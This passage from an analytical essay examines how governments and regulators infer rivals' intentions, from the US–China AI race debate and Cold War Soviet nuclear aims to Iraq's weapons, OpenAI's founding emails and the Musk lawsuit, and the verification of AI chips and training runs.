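Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that it has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. He also warns that the idea could be self-fulfilling, because if Chinese leaders come to believe that America is racing for permanent dominance, they may decide that they have to race too.

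The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 shortly before an AI conference opened in Shanghai, declares in its first line that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was in Shanghai for the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. American limits on chip exports may strengthen the belief in a race. They give China a reason to make its own chips, and some Americans then see the Chinese chip industry as proof of a race, although a frightened country would build one too.

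Chinese observers can also make the errors Jervis describes. A Chinese analyst might read the commission's recommendation as American policy, when it was only advice to Congress. Washington was divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. But an analyst in Beijing who expected hostility could dismiss the loosening as the result of lobbying by Nvidia and treat the recommendation as the real American policy.

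The prophecy has not clearly come true yet. More than a year after the commission's report, China still promised only to "explore" paths to general AI in its Five-Year Plan. This counts against the idea that American talk quickly pushes Beijing into a race, though it doesn't rule out a slower effect. Critics of the race could also exaggerate America's influence, because Chinese leaders have their own reasons for wanting or not wanting AGI, and a breakthrough by DeepSeek might matter more to them than a speech in Washington.

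If China does begin to race, hawks will say that it always meant to, and critics will say that America provoked it. The timing could help to decide between them. Evidence of a large Chinese programme from before 2024 would support the hawks, while the critics would have a stronger case if the programme began after an American one and Chinese officials justified it to each other as a response.

### An assessor's interest and the truth of the assessment

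Because AI companies stand to profit from a race with China, their claims that China is racing are weaker evidence, but they aren't evidence that the race is a myth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of an AI company would say China is racing with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the statement would raise a 30% belief to about 33%. An official who hears it should raise their estimate only slightly.

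Helberg's case is similar. Transformer notes that he advises the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military and has long warned about China. That is a good reason not to take his word for his claim. But Lovely's objection that the commission's report contained no evidence for the claim is better, and it would be just as good if Helberg had no connection to any company.

The critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research organisations that, by its account, helped to shape the Biden administration's ideas about AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that groups with privileged information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. That is a reason to check such groups' claims, but it doesn't show which are false. Germany was rearming in the 1930s, even though the British armed forces stood to gain bigger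 budgets from warnings about it.

Testimony is more useful when it goes against what a person would be expected to say. The physicist Steve Hsu had spent years predicting that China would overtake the West in science and technology. In the comment that Obsolete reprinted, Gwern reports that Hsu met Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024 and came back saying that they had no interest in an AI arms race. Given his record, Hsu would have been more likely than most to notice a race and announce it. But his contacts may not have known the top leaders' plans, and he spoke to them before DeepSeek's success gave those leaders a reason to reconsider.

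## What internal records showed when they were opened

Outsiders can occasionally check their inferences about an actor against its internal records, when a government falls, a foreign army captures its files, or a court makes a company hand over its emails. They have been able to do this for the Soviet Union's nuclear aims, Iraq's weapons and OpenAI's founding mission.

### Soviet nuclear aims

Between about 1975 and 1985, an influential group of American analysts believed that the Soviet Union was ready to start a nuclear war and expected to win it, a view that Team B had encouraged. John Hines, a US Army officer trained as a Soviet specialist, worked among these analysts and thought their evidence was much more ambiguous than they admitted. From 1990 he questioned generals, missile experts and Communist Party officials who had taken part in Soviet decisions. He, Ellis Mishulovich and John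 Shull wrote up the results for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995). Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), drew on the same interviews.

Former Soviet officials interviewed in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) described leaders who dreaded nuclear war. In a 1972 exercise, the leadership heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to push the practice button, and asked his defence minister if this was definitely an exercise. The paper also mentions a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study, which found that the country couldn't win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

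The American analysts had seen real weapons and read real texts, but the interviewees gave other explanations for them:

| What the analysts saw | What many of them inferred | How Soviet insiders explained it |
|---|---|---|
| More missiles than silos to put them in | a reserve for reloading during a long nuclear war | factories kept producing missiles that nobody had ordered |
| Many types of missile | a plan that needed them all | rival designers each got their own missile into production |
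| Stronger silos and mobile missiles | preparation to fight and survive a nuclear war | a way to make sure the country could strike back |
| Military writing about how to fight a nuclear war | leaders who thought they could win one | preparation in case deterrence failed |

The director of a missile factory once asked Dmitry Ustinov, who became Soviet defence minister in 1976, to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what the army would do with them, and the director asked how else he would feed his workers. Ustinov took the missiles. According to a 1979 Soviet study, the country stored ten times as many missiles as it needed for alert duty. In Allison's terms, American analysts had treated the Soviet state as a unitary actor, when bargaining and routine explained more of what they saw.

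Translations misled both sides. Some American analysts translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting", which sounded like a special doctrine. Soviet translators rendered American "deterrence" as *ustrashenie*, which means frightening somebody, but used *sderzhivanie* ("restraint") for their own policy. Hines also blames a difference in who wrote about strategy. Soviet generals published articles about waging war, whereas most public writing about American nuclear strategy came from political scientists and lawyers interested in preventing it. Comparing these texts made the Soviet Union seem much keener on war.

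Soviet officials made similar mistakes about the United States. Nearly all the interviewees said they had thought it was preparing to strike first. One reason was that satellite photographs showed American missile silos close together and poorly protected. The missiles seemed useful only for a first strike because they couldn't survive an attack. But Soviet planners had calculated the damage from warheads that exploded on the ground, while American planners preferred explosions in the air. The silos therefore looked more vulnerable to the Soviets than to the Americans.

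Some more optimistic American analysts were also wrong to think Moscow had accepted nuclear equality. It was seeking superiority because Soviet strategists thought a balance would be unstable. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the Soviet leadership also kept the option of attacking first if it saw the United States preparing to strike, although American officials came to think this was unlikely.

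#### How far to trust the interviews

The people Hines interviewed had little reason to admit wanting a nuclear war. Retired generals also had a motive to blame the arms industry for the size of the arsenal. But officials who had worked with the industry gave much the same explanation for the arsenal's size, even though it made them look bad. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, still wasn't persuaded.

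Hines couldn't check the interviews against Soviet files because those from after 1963 were almost completely closed. He also had a stake in the answer, having co-written a 1983 article arguing that Western analysts' fear of early Soviet nuclear use came more from NATO's plans than from Soviet thinking. He relied partly on his own experience to judge which interviewees to believe. He tried to reduce the other problems by asking people from different organisations the same questions, usually separately.

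He also concludes that senior American officials had judged the Soviet Union better than their analysts did, because the officials examined the raw data themselves. But he interviewed them in late 1991, when hindsight could have made them remember their judgments as more accurate than they were.

The interviews are more convincing on disagreements among Soviet leaders. In July 1969 Brezhnev gathered 50 to 60 people near Yalta to choose between two missiles. One carried six warheads, and the other carried four but was more likely to survive an attack. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the country should be able to strike back after an American attack rather than depend on striking first. Brezhnev approved both missiles and adopted Keldysh's principle. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted as many warheads as possible for a first strike. When an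 official came to his country house to collect his signature, Grechko left through the back door and stayed away for hours. He did sign, but then spent years delaying the work the decision required.

A spy who stole the signed decision in 1969 would have had a genuine record of Soviet policy but would have misjudged what the defence ministry was going to do. An American could just as easily have listened only to Grechko and missed the policy that eventually prevailed.

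The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a collection of essays on the agency's Soviet analysis, contains a complaint that American estimates almost never considered that Soviet plans might be a response to American ones. Hines's interviewees thought that competition with the United States had driven improvements in Soviet weapons, such as missiles with several warheads, but that the factories would have kept producing large numbers of them whatever Washington did.

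### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies stated in an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had some good reasons to be suspicious. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that his nuclear programme had been much more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had realised. He then obstructed the inspectors for years, and Iraq never fully accounted for what it had made.

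The newer evidence was poor. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium, but specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for ordinary rockets. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but admitted years later that he had made them up. Without Iraq's history, analysts would probably have been more sceptical of both pieces of evidence.

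After the invasion of March 2003, the large, US-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and questioned the people who would have made them. It concluded that in 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed its chemical weapons and abandoned its nuclear programme. The estimate was therefore badly wrong about Iraq's capability, but less wrong about Saddam's aims. The group's chapter on *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that he wanted to end international sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. Charles Duelfer, who delivered the group's final report in 2004 as Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence, described the weapons as a tool for Saddam's ambitions rather than an end in themselves.

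The finding about Saddam's aims is less certain than the finding about his weapons. Investigators can search a warehouse, but they had to infer what Saddam would have done after sanctions that hadn't yet ended. The group found no written plan for reviving the weapons. Saddam's aides said they understood what he wanted from years of working for him and from occasional remarks. The Washington Times (2004) quotes Duelfer's warning that "one should not look for much of an audit trail on WMD". (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.)

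The group thought Saddam dominated Iraq so completely that the country's strategic aims were his alone, which left only one person's intentions to infer. But his officials had learned not to disagree with him, so they may have described something he had only mentioned as his settled policy.

#### Why Saddam left others in doubt

It isn't obvious why Saddam didn't do everything he could to prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a US military study led by the historian Kevin Woods, looked for an answer in captured Iraqi records and interviews with Saddam's former officials. One of them, Ali Hassan al-Majid, recalled Saddam telling a meeting that Iraq had none. When somebody suggested removing all doubt about this, Saddam refused because it might encourage Israel to attack. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more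 about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out.

On this account, Saddam needed the United Nations to believe he had no weapons, so that it would lift sanctions, but he wanted Iran and Israel to think he might have some. Anything that convinced one audience would also reach the other.

Late in 2002, Saddam Hussein began to cooperate more with weapons inspectors, and this misled the Americans. They intercepted a message in which Iraqi officers discussed removing the words "nerve agents" from their radio instructions. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations in February 2003 that this showed Iraq was hiding its weapons. Woods and his colleagues concluded from the captured records that the regime had been trying to comply with the inspections and wanted to remove anything that might look suspicious. A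 regime that had nerve gas and one that feared being accused of having it would both have sent such a message, so it shouldn't have changed anyone's mind about whether Iraq had the weapons.

Historians disagree about whether Saddam was bluffing. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who also used Iraqi sources, argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that the regime was afraid to admit how much it had lied and had trouble getting its own officials to cooperate with inspectors. Saddam's remark about Israel fits either account, since it could have been his reason for staying silent or an excuse he gave his colleagues. When he spoke to the FBI, he was a prisoner who expected to stand trial and may have wanted to be remembered as a strategist.

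Some senior Iraqi officials, while in American custody after the war, still thought Iraq might have had weapons of mass destruction hidden somewhere, though they insisted they had never seen any. If the CIA had recruited one of them in 2002, his honest, firsthand report would have been wrong.

The best evidence before the war came from the inspectors, who returned in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. Each empty site was weak evidence, since Iraq is large, but together they should have considerably lowered the estimated odds that stockpiles existed. Analysts who expected deception could conclude that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons. They had some excuse, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before. David Kay, the Survey Group's first leader, pointed out in his *Statement on the Interim Progress Report* that everyone had been working with incomplete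 and often false data, some of it supplied by Iraq.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) later compared the pre-war estimates with what investigators found, and treated the regime's intent separately from its weapons. Outsiders had combined the two, and Saddam's real hostility made the evidence for weapons seem stronger to them than it was.

### OpenAI's founding mission

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company that wanted to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Many people concluded that OpenAI intended to remain a non-profit and give its discoveries away.

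OpenAI worded its legal documents more carefully than its announcement. In its certificate of incorporation, it promised to make technology open source for the public benefit only "when applicable". An outsider would have learned more by reading the certificate closely than by reading only the announcement.

By 2026 OpenAI had a for-profit business worth hundreds of billions of dollars and kept its best models secret. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued it in 2024, along with Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The lawsuit made public much of what the founders had written to each other.

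#### The emails

The emails suggest that the founders were never as committed to openness as they seemed. In January 2016, a few weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and others that the company should become less open as it got closer to powerful AI. He thought that for now, sharing everything was a good way to recruit researchers, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

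The non-profit structure was also negotiable. In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that the technology could belong to the world through some sort of non-profit, while the people who built it would be paid like employees of a successful start-up. In 2017 the founders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and discussed a for-profit company. Musk wanted to control it. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he proposed in early 2018 either to take a majority stake or to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that year.

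In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He feared that Musk would end up with absolute control over AGI, and he told Altman, "we don't understand your cost function." (A cost function is a formula for what a program is designed to minimise.) Sutskever couldn't see why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked if AGI was truly his main motivation. Although he had worked with Altman for nearly two years, Sutskever had the same problem as the regulator watching Tarnbrook.

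Musk answered that the others should either leave to do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it unless they committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

#### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's private journal, and court filings made parts of it public in January 2026. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November of that year he wrote that if OpenAI became a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a public purpose) three months after committing itself to the non-profit, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong to steal the non-profit from Musk.

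Musk reads these notes as showing that Altman and Brockman took his money for a charity while planning to enrich themselves. OpenAI accused him of quoting the journal out of context. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that his donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

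The journal is about as close to firsthand information as an outsider can get, because Brockman was writing for himself. But people use journals to try out ideas that they later reject. Someone who writes that an act would be wrong may be planning it, arguing himself out of it, or both. The line about a billion dollars is good evidence that Brockman thought about money, but not that money was his deciding motive. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging lines, as OpenAI did to publish the emails that embarrassed Musk.

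The entry about the lie is more informative than the one about money. It suggests that by late 2017 Brockman thought OpenAI might soon become a for-profit company and knew that Musk would have reason to feel deceived. An executive who firmly intended to keep the non-profit would have been much less likely to write it. The entry is weak evidence of what the founders intended in 2015, though, because they had since learned how expensive their project would be. They may have described their plans honestly in the public statement and changed them two years later.

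#### Musk's own aims

OpenAI's side used the same kind of evidence against Musk. Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit xAI, the rival Musk founded in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In February 2025, Musk led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. In the lawsuit, he asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, which would have helped xAI whatever his reasons were.

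Musk's attempts to take control of OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 are harder to reconcile with his case than his ownership of xAI. If he had thought OpenAI's mission required it to remain a non-profit, he is unlikely to have offered to make it part of a car company. He could still have believed that he would protect the mission better than Altman would. The offers also don't show whether Altman and Brockman misled him later.

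The emails and the journal therefore support a less dramatic account than either side gave. All the founders whose emails became public were willing by 2017 to consider a for-profit company, and they fell out mostly over who would run it. They may all have wanted AI to benefit humanity, but that aim was vague enough to fit every structure they discussed. The founders saw the non-profit structure and the openness as means they could change, while outsiders had treated them as part of OpenAI's purpose.

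#### What the court decided

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. On 18 May a jury of nine decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims.

The jury found that Musk's two claims against OpenAI and its founders came too late, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing, and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that it did not rule on the merits. For the same reason, the jury didn't consider whether Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had helped. Nor did it consider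 OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business.

To meet the filing deadlines, any harm to Musk had to have come after August 2021 for his first claim and after August 2022 for his second. According to Schrager's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. The more the for-profit company looked like the betrayal, the harder it was for Musk to explain why he waited until 2024 to sue.

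The verdict is almost no evidence of the founders' intentions, because the jury could have reached it whether or not the founders had deceived Musk. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, but she was talking about the timing. OpenAI's lead lawyer nevertheless described the verdict as a judgement that the lawsuit was a contrivance, while Musk said that Altman and Brockman had certainly stolen a charity and that the only question was when.

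Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times still described this as a vow that summer. Some headlines about an appeal refer to a different case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported xAI's notice of appeal on 13 July. In an appeal by Musk, the judges would review a decision about deadlines, so even if he won, someone else might have to decide what the founders intended.

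### Why the opened files are not a fair sample

Outsiders had made serious mistakes in all three cases, but this doesn't mean outsiders are usually wrong. Hines went to Moscow because American analysts had disagreed for years. The Iraq Survey Group's findings became famous because the weapons weren't there. OpenAI's emails became public because its founders fell out and went to court. As a made-up example, suppose outsiders judge 100 actors and are wrong about 10. If researchers open files mainly where there has been a scandal or a surprise, they might see eight of the errors and only two of the successes, and conclude that outsiders are wrong 80% of the time.

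Researchers also can't count on finding the most important records. Saddam gave many of his instructions aloud, and some Soviet officials died without disclosing all they knew. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, killed himself six months after his second interview with Hines, and three other retired officials died before Hines could question them.

Future records may also be less candid. Brockman's journal was informative partly because he didn't expect Musk's lawyers to read it. After the trial, any AI company executive who keeps a journal knows it might end up in court. Some will stop writing down their doubts, and others may write their entries with a judge in mind.

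## Acting when intentions remain uncertain

Regulators and governments usually have to act long before internal records become available. Sebastian Rosato thinks great powers should never expect to know each other's intentions in time, though his critics think they can learn enough to cooperate.

### Rosato's argument

Rosato first considers firsthand information. Only a handful of people know a great power's plans for using force against a rival. In his policy brief for International Security, he points out that even in a democracy they want to keep the plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if asked.

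Observers have to infer intentions from declarations, interests and actions. Declarations are unreliable because an aggressor may want to look peaceful to lull its victims, and a peaceful state may want to look dangerous to deter attackers. Interests are hard to establish even afterwards. Historians who have read the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination.

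Rosato thinks actions are no better as evidence of intentions. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because the cuts would leave them vulnerable. Buying only defensive weapons doesn't work as a signal either, since governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference couldn't agree on which weapons were defensive. He also argues that bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations have required too little of their members for membership to show peaceful intent. He overstates this, because the UN Charter does require members to refrain from the threat or use of force. But the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto penalties against themselves.

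Even an observer who overcame all these problems would know only what a state intends now. Past conduct is a good guide to the future only if the same leader still has the same goals in the same circumstances.

In his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato calls this view *intentions pessimism* and tests it on five cases in which great powers supposedly trusted each other, including the friendship that developed between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the end of the Cold War. Irfan reports that Rosato found continued uncertainty in all five. On Rosato's account, Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped competing with the United States because they lacked the resources to continue, not because they had come to trust it.

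### Kydd's small first step

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Haas and Owen all took part in a published exchange with Rosato. Haas and Owen defend ideology and regime type as evidence of intentions. Glaser and Kydd had already argued elsewhere that states can learn from costly actions, as Yoder and Haynes explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). Part of Glaser's argument is that arming against a rival that may be peaceful is sure to make relations worse, so it may be safer to try some cooperation and see what happens.

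Pessimists reply that a suitable gesture hardly ever exists, because a gesture safe enough for a frightened peaceful state to make is one that a hostile state will make too.

Kydd's model is an answer to this objection. Two states deal with each other twice, and each time both decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Yoder and Haynes use these payoffs:

| Type of state | Both cooperate | It cooperates, the other defects | It defects, the other cooperates | Both defect |
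|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Peaceful and hostile states lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but only a hostile state would rather exploit a partner than cooperate with it. If two states met only once, a peaceful state would cooperate only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to be peaceful.

Now suppose that the first meeting is about something smaller, so that its payoffs are those in the table multiplied by $\alpha$. If $t$ is below 50%, the payoffs imply that peaceful states will cooperate in the first round and hostile ones won't, provided that

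$$2t\le\alpha\le\frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

If $\alpha$ is below the lower limit, the first round is worth so little that a hostile state would behave well and wait for the larger prize. If it is above the upper limit, a peaceful state won't take the risk. Some value of $\alpha$ always lies between these limits, which is why Kydd believes that peaceful states can identify each other however little they trust each other at first.

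The range can be very narrow, though. If $t$ is 20%, the first deal has to be worth between 40% and 67% as much as the second. If $t$ is 5%, it has to be worth between 10% and about 11%. Governments can't measure each other's payoffs that precisely, so when trust is low they would need luck to find a deal that works.

Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, peaceful players identified each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than the model predicts. Even the best signals left players with considerable doubt, many pairs of peaceful players still competed, and low initial trust did more damage than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes conclude that pessimism doesn't explain what rational states would do but may describe how people behave. Laboratory players risk far less than a country does, so the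 experiment can't show which mistakes a government would make.

In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his book, Rosato argues that optimists greatly exaggerate the odds of getting reliable information, and that great powers can hardly ever trust each other.

### How sure a government has to be

Even if Rosato is right that states are never confident of each other's intentions, Glaser and Kydd could also be right that evidence should change what states do. Many decisions don't require near-certainty, and the disagreement matters less for those than for decisions that do.

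The regulator is still unsure whether Tarnbrook is aggressive. In this example, which uses invented numbers, Tarnbrook would do 100 units of harm if it were, and the regulator can choose one of four responses.

| Response | Cost | Harm it would prevent | Best choice if the chance that Tarnbrook is aggressive is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | below 5% |
| Require safety reports | 1 | 20 | 5% to 20% |
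| Send inspectors | 9 | 60 | 20% to 60% |
| Ban larger models | 33 | 100 | above 60% |

If new evidence lowers the chance from 70% to 40%, the regulator should replace the ban with inspectors, even though it still doesn't know whether to trust the company. If the evidence lowers the chance from 50% to 30%, the regulator should keep its current policy.

If the possible harm is instead 10,000 and the responses cost the same, the ban is the best choice whenever the chance is above 0.6%. No evidence about a company's intentions is likely to bring the regulator's estimate below that, so in practice the regulator should behave as Rosato expects. The same is true of a government that thinks a rival's AI could destroy it.

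But this conclusion holds only if the precaution is itself safe. A ban on larger models may only cost money, but a government that responds to a rival by racing or attacking could cause the disaster it fears. If acting and not acting could both be catastrophic, the government must again compare probabilities, and even weak evidence about intentions is useful.

Rosato's own history supports the view that states can set policy without first trusting each other. Irfan notes that in the 1890s Britain had more dangerous rivals than the distant United States. If Britain stopped competing with the United States while still doubting its intentions, it must have been comparing risks.

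How a government takes precautions also affects what it can learn. According to Yoder, a state has reason to reassure another only if the other would otherwise harm it. He also cites Thomas Schelling's observation that a threat works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. If Beijing believes that American limits on chip exports will stay in place whatever it does, the limits give it no reason to show restraint, and Washington can't infer much from a lack of restraint.

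### Planning on capabilities instead

Military planners often say they avoid the problem by preparing for what a rival could do instead of what it wants to do. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote down the relationship between the two:

$$\text{perceived threat}=\text{estimated capability}\times\text{estimated intent}$$

Planning based only on capabilities amounts to setting intent at its maximum. In this example, capability ranges from 0 to 10 and intent from 0 to 1, and the numbers are again invented.

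| Country | Capability | Estimated intent | Perceived threat | Threat if intent is fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ally | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Uncertain rival | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Weak enemy | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |

If governments judged threats by military capability alone, a heavily armed ally would rank above a weakly armed declared enemy. Hardly any government plans this way. The political scientist Alexander Wendt remarked that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. American planners who claim to ignore intentions have usually already considered them in deciding which countries' forces to count.

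If one side treats its rival's intentions as fixed, the rival can seem less threatening only by disarming. If both sides in a security dilemma reason this way, each will respond to every increase in the other's forces, even if neither has hostile plans.

Planners have good reason to look beyond current intentions, because a warship takes years to build and may serve for another thirty, while a government can change after one election. They can allow for this without assuming the worst. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the strong ally will come under a government whose intent would be 0.6. Its expected intent is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.1, and the perceived threat roughly doubles, from 0.4 to 0.84. That might justify some precautions, but far fewer than a threat of 8 would.

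Singer's formula is only a rough guide, because intent has no natural unit and capability and intent can affect each other. A state may become more ambitious as it becomes stronger, which is part of the type shift problem.

Some precautions make sense whatever the rival intends. To prevent attacks on AI projects, Karl Mueller recommends making data centres and networks more resilient and improving the ability to trace cyberattacks, in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Such measures protect a country without giving it much new power to attack others, so they are less likely to frighten a peaceful rival. They may be expensive, though, and private companies own most of the facilities that would need the work.

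### Why AI capability is also hard to read

Capability-based planning assumes that observers can at least see capability. They can count missile silos, for example, which have only one use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in another chapter of the RAND collection that AI is much harder to assess, because the same system can often do both civilian and military work.

Vaynman and Volpe give the example of drones that monitor crops. With small changes to the software, the same fleet could look for enemy troops or attack them. A self-steering cargo ship with no crew could carry missile launchers and still look like any other cargo ship. A model that helps discover drugs could help design a pathogen in the same laboratory. In each case the observer can see a civilian capability but has to guess how quickly the owner could convert it. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could shorten some conversions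 from months to hours.

AI is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. A country can let inspectors into a nuclear power station without revealing much about its army or its banks, but inspectors who examined its most capable AI models might learn about both. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI is therefore in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors can't distinguish military from civilian uses without seeing secrets that no state wants to share.

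Vaynman and Volpe don't think military and civilian AI will inevitably be hard to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Later both countries put their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, and kept launching satellites from above ground. This made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, though neither country did it for that purpose. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies could agree to make military AI distinguishable on purpose, for example by running it on distinct hardware or giving it a technical marker.

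A marker would show that a system was military, but an unmarked system would not necessarily be civilian, because a state that wanted to hide a weapons project would leave the marker out. Vaynman and Volpe respond that early commitments make later cheating harder. Iran had more trouble hiding its nuclear activities because it had already accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran is an imperfect comparison, though, because inspectors there were looking for uranium, which is much easier to identify than military software.

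### What inspectors could verify

The economists Baliga and Sjöström model arms inspections in which one country doesn't know whether another has advanced weapons, or whether it is the kind of country that might pass them to terrorists. Even inspectors who never make mistakes can find out only whether it has the weapons, not what kind of country it is.

This limitation matters much less if the inspectors find nothing, because a country without the weapons can't share them, whatever its intentions. If the inspectors find weapons, the country's intentions matter as much as before. AI inspectors would usually be in the second situation, because most countries and companies will openly have powerful chips and models and say they are for peaceful purposes.

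| What outsiders check | What they could establish | What remains open about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, through sales records, serial numbers and visits | how many chips an owner has, and where | whether the chips will run a chatbot or plan air raids |
| Data centres, through satellite images and power use | where they are, how large they are and when they expand | who uses them, and whether for training or for serving customers |
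| Large training runs, through records kept by the chips | whether a run stayed within an agreed limit | why the developer wanted the model, and how it will change or use it later |
| Procedures inside a company, through documents, interviews and outside staff | whether the company ran its tests, and who overruled whom | whether managers would keep the procedures once they became expensive |

Counting chips is useful because the number of chips limits how large a training run can be. An AI chip common in 2024 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A secret cluster of 1,000 would need almost 25 years to do the same. Inspectors who can find every large cluster therefore don't need to worry much about small ones, at least until more efficient training methods let smaller clusters produce the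 same abilities.

According to Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, nuclear inspectors concentrate on a bottleneck, the production of uranium and plutonium, which requires large facilities or leaves detectable traces. The final assembly of a bomb can happen in a small laboratory. A state can therefore "hedge" by building up its technical abilities under a legal civilian programme and putting off the decision to make a weapon. Even if inspectors measure all its uranium correctly, they may not know whether it will build a weapon, perhaps because its leaders haven't decided.

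Inspectors also have to know where to look. Nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared sites until Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991. They then gained broader powers in countries that agreed to them. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would likewise have to check both that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't be used against it and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second check could require tracking a large share of a country's computing power.

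### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the inspections it requires. An agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating. But inspectors who can see that much may also learn where a country is weak, and their government could use this in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to verify compliance and still safe to grant.

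Suppose the access given to inspectors is scored from 0 to 10, using invented numbers. If inspectors need 3 to check a nuclear power station and the host can safely allow 6, the two sides can agree on any level from 3 to 6. But if inspectors need 7 to check a military AI model and the host can safely allow only 4, they can't make a deal, even if both sides would honour it.

Refusing inspection is weak evidence of bad intentions, because an inspection can reveal other things that a state or company has reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman discuss Iraq after the Gulf War, when full openness about its weapons would have exposed the regime's vulnerability. Similarly, an AI company that won't let a government examine its models may be hiding a dangerous project, or it may fear that its methods will leak to competitors.

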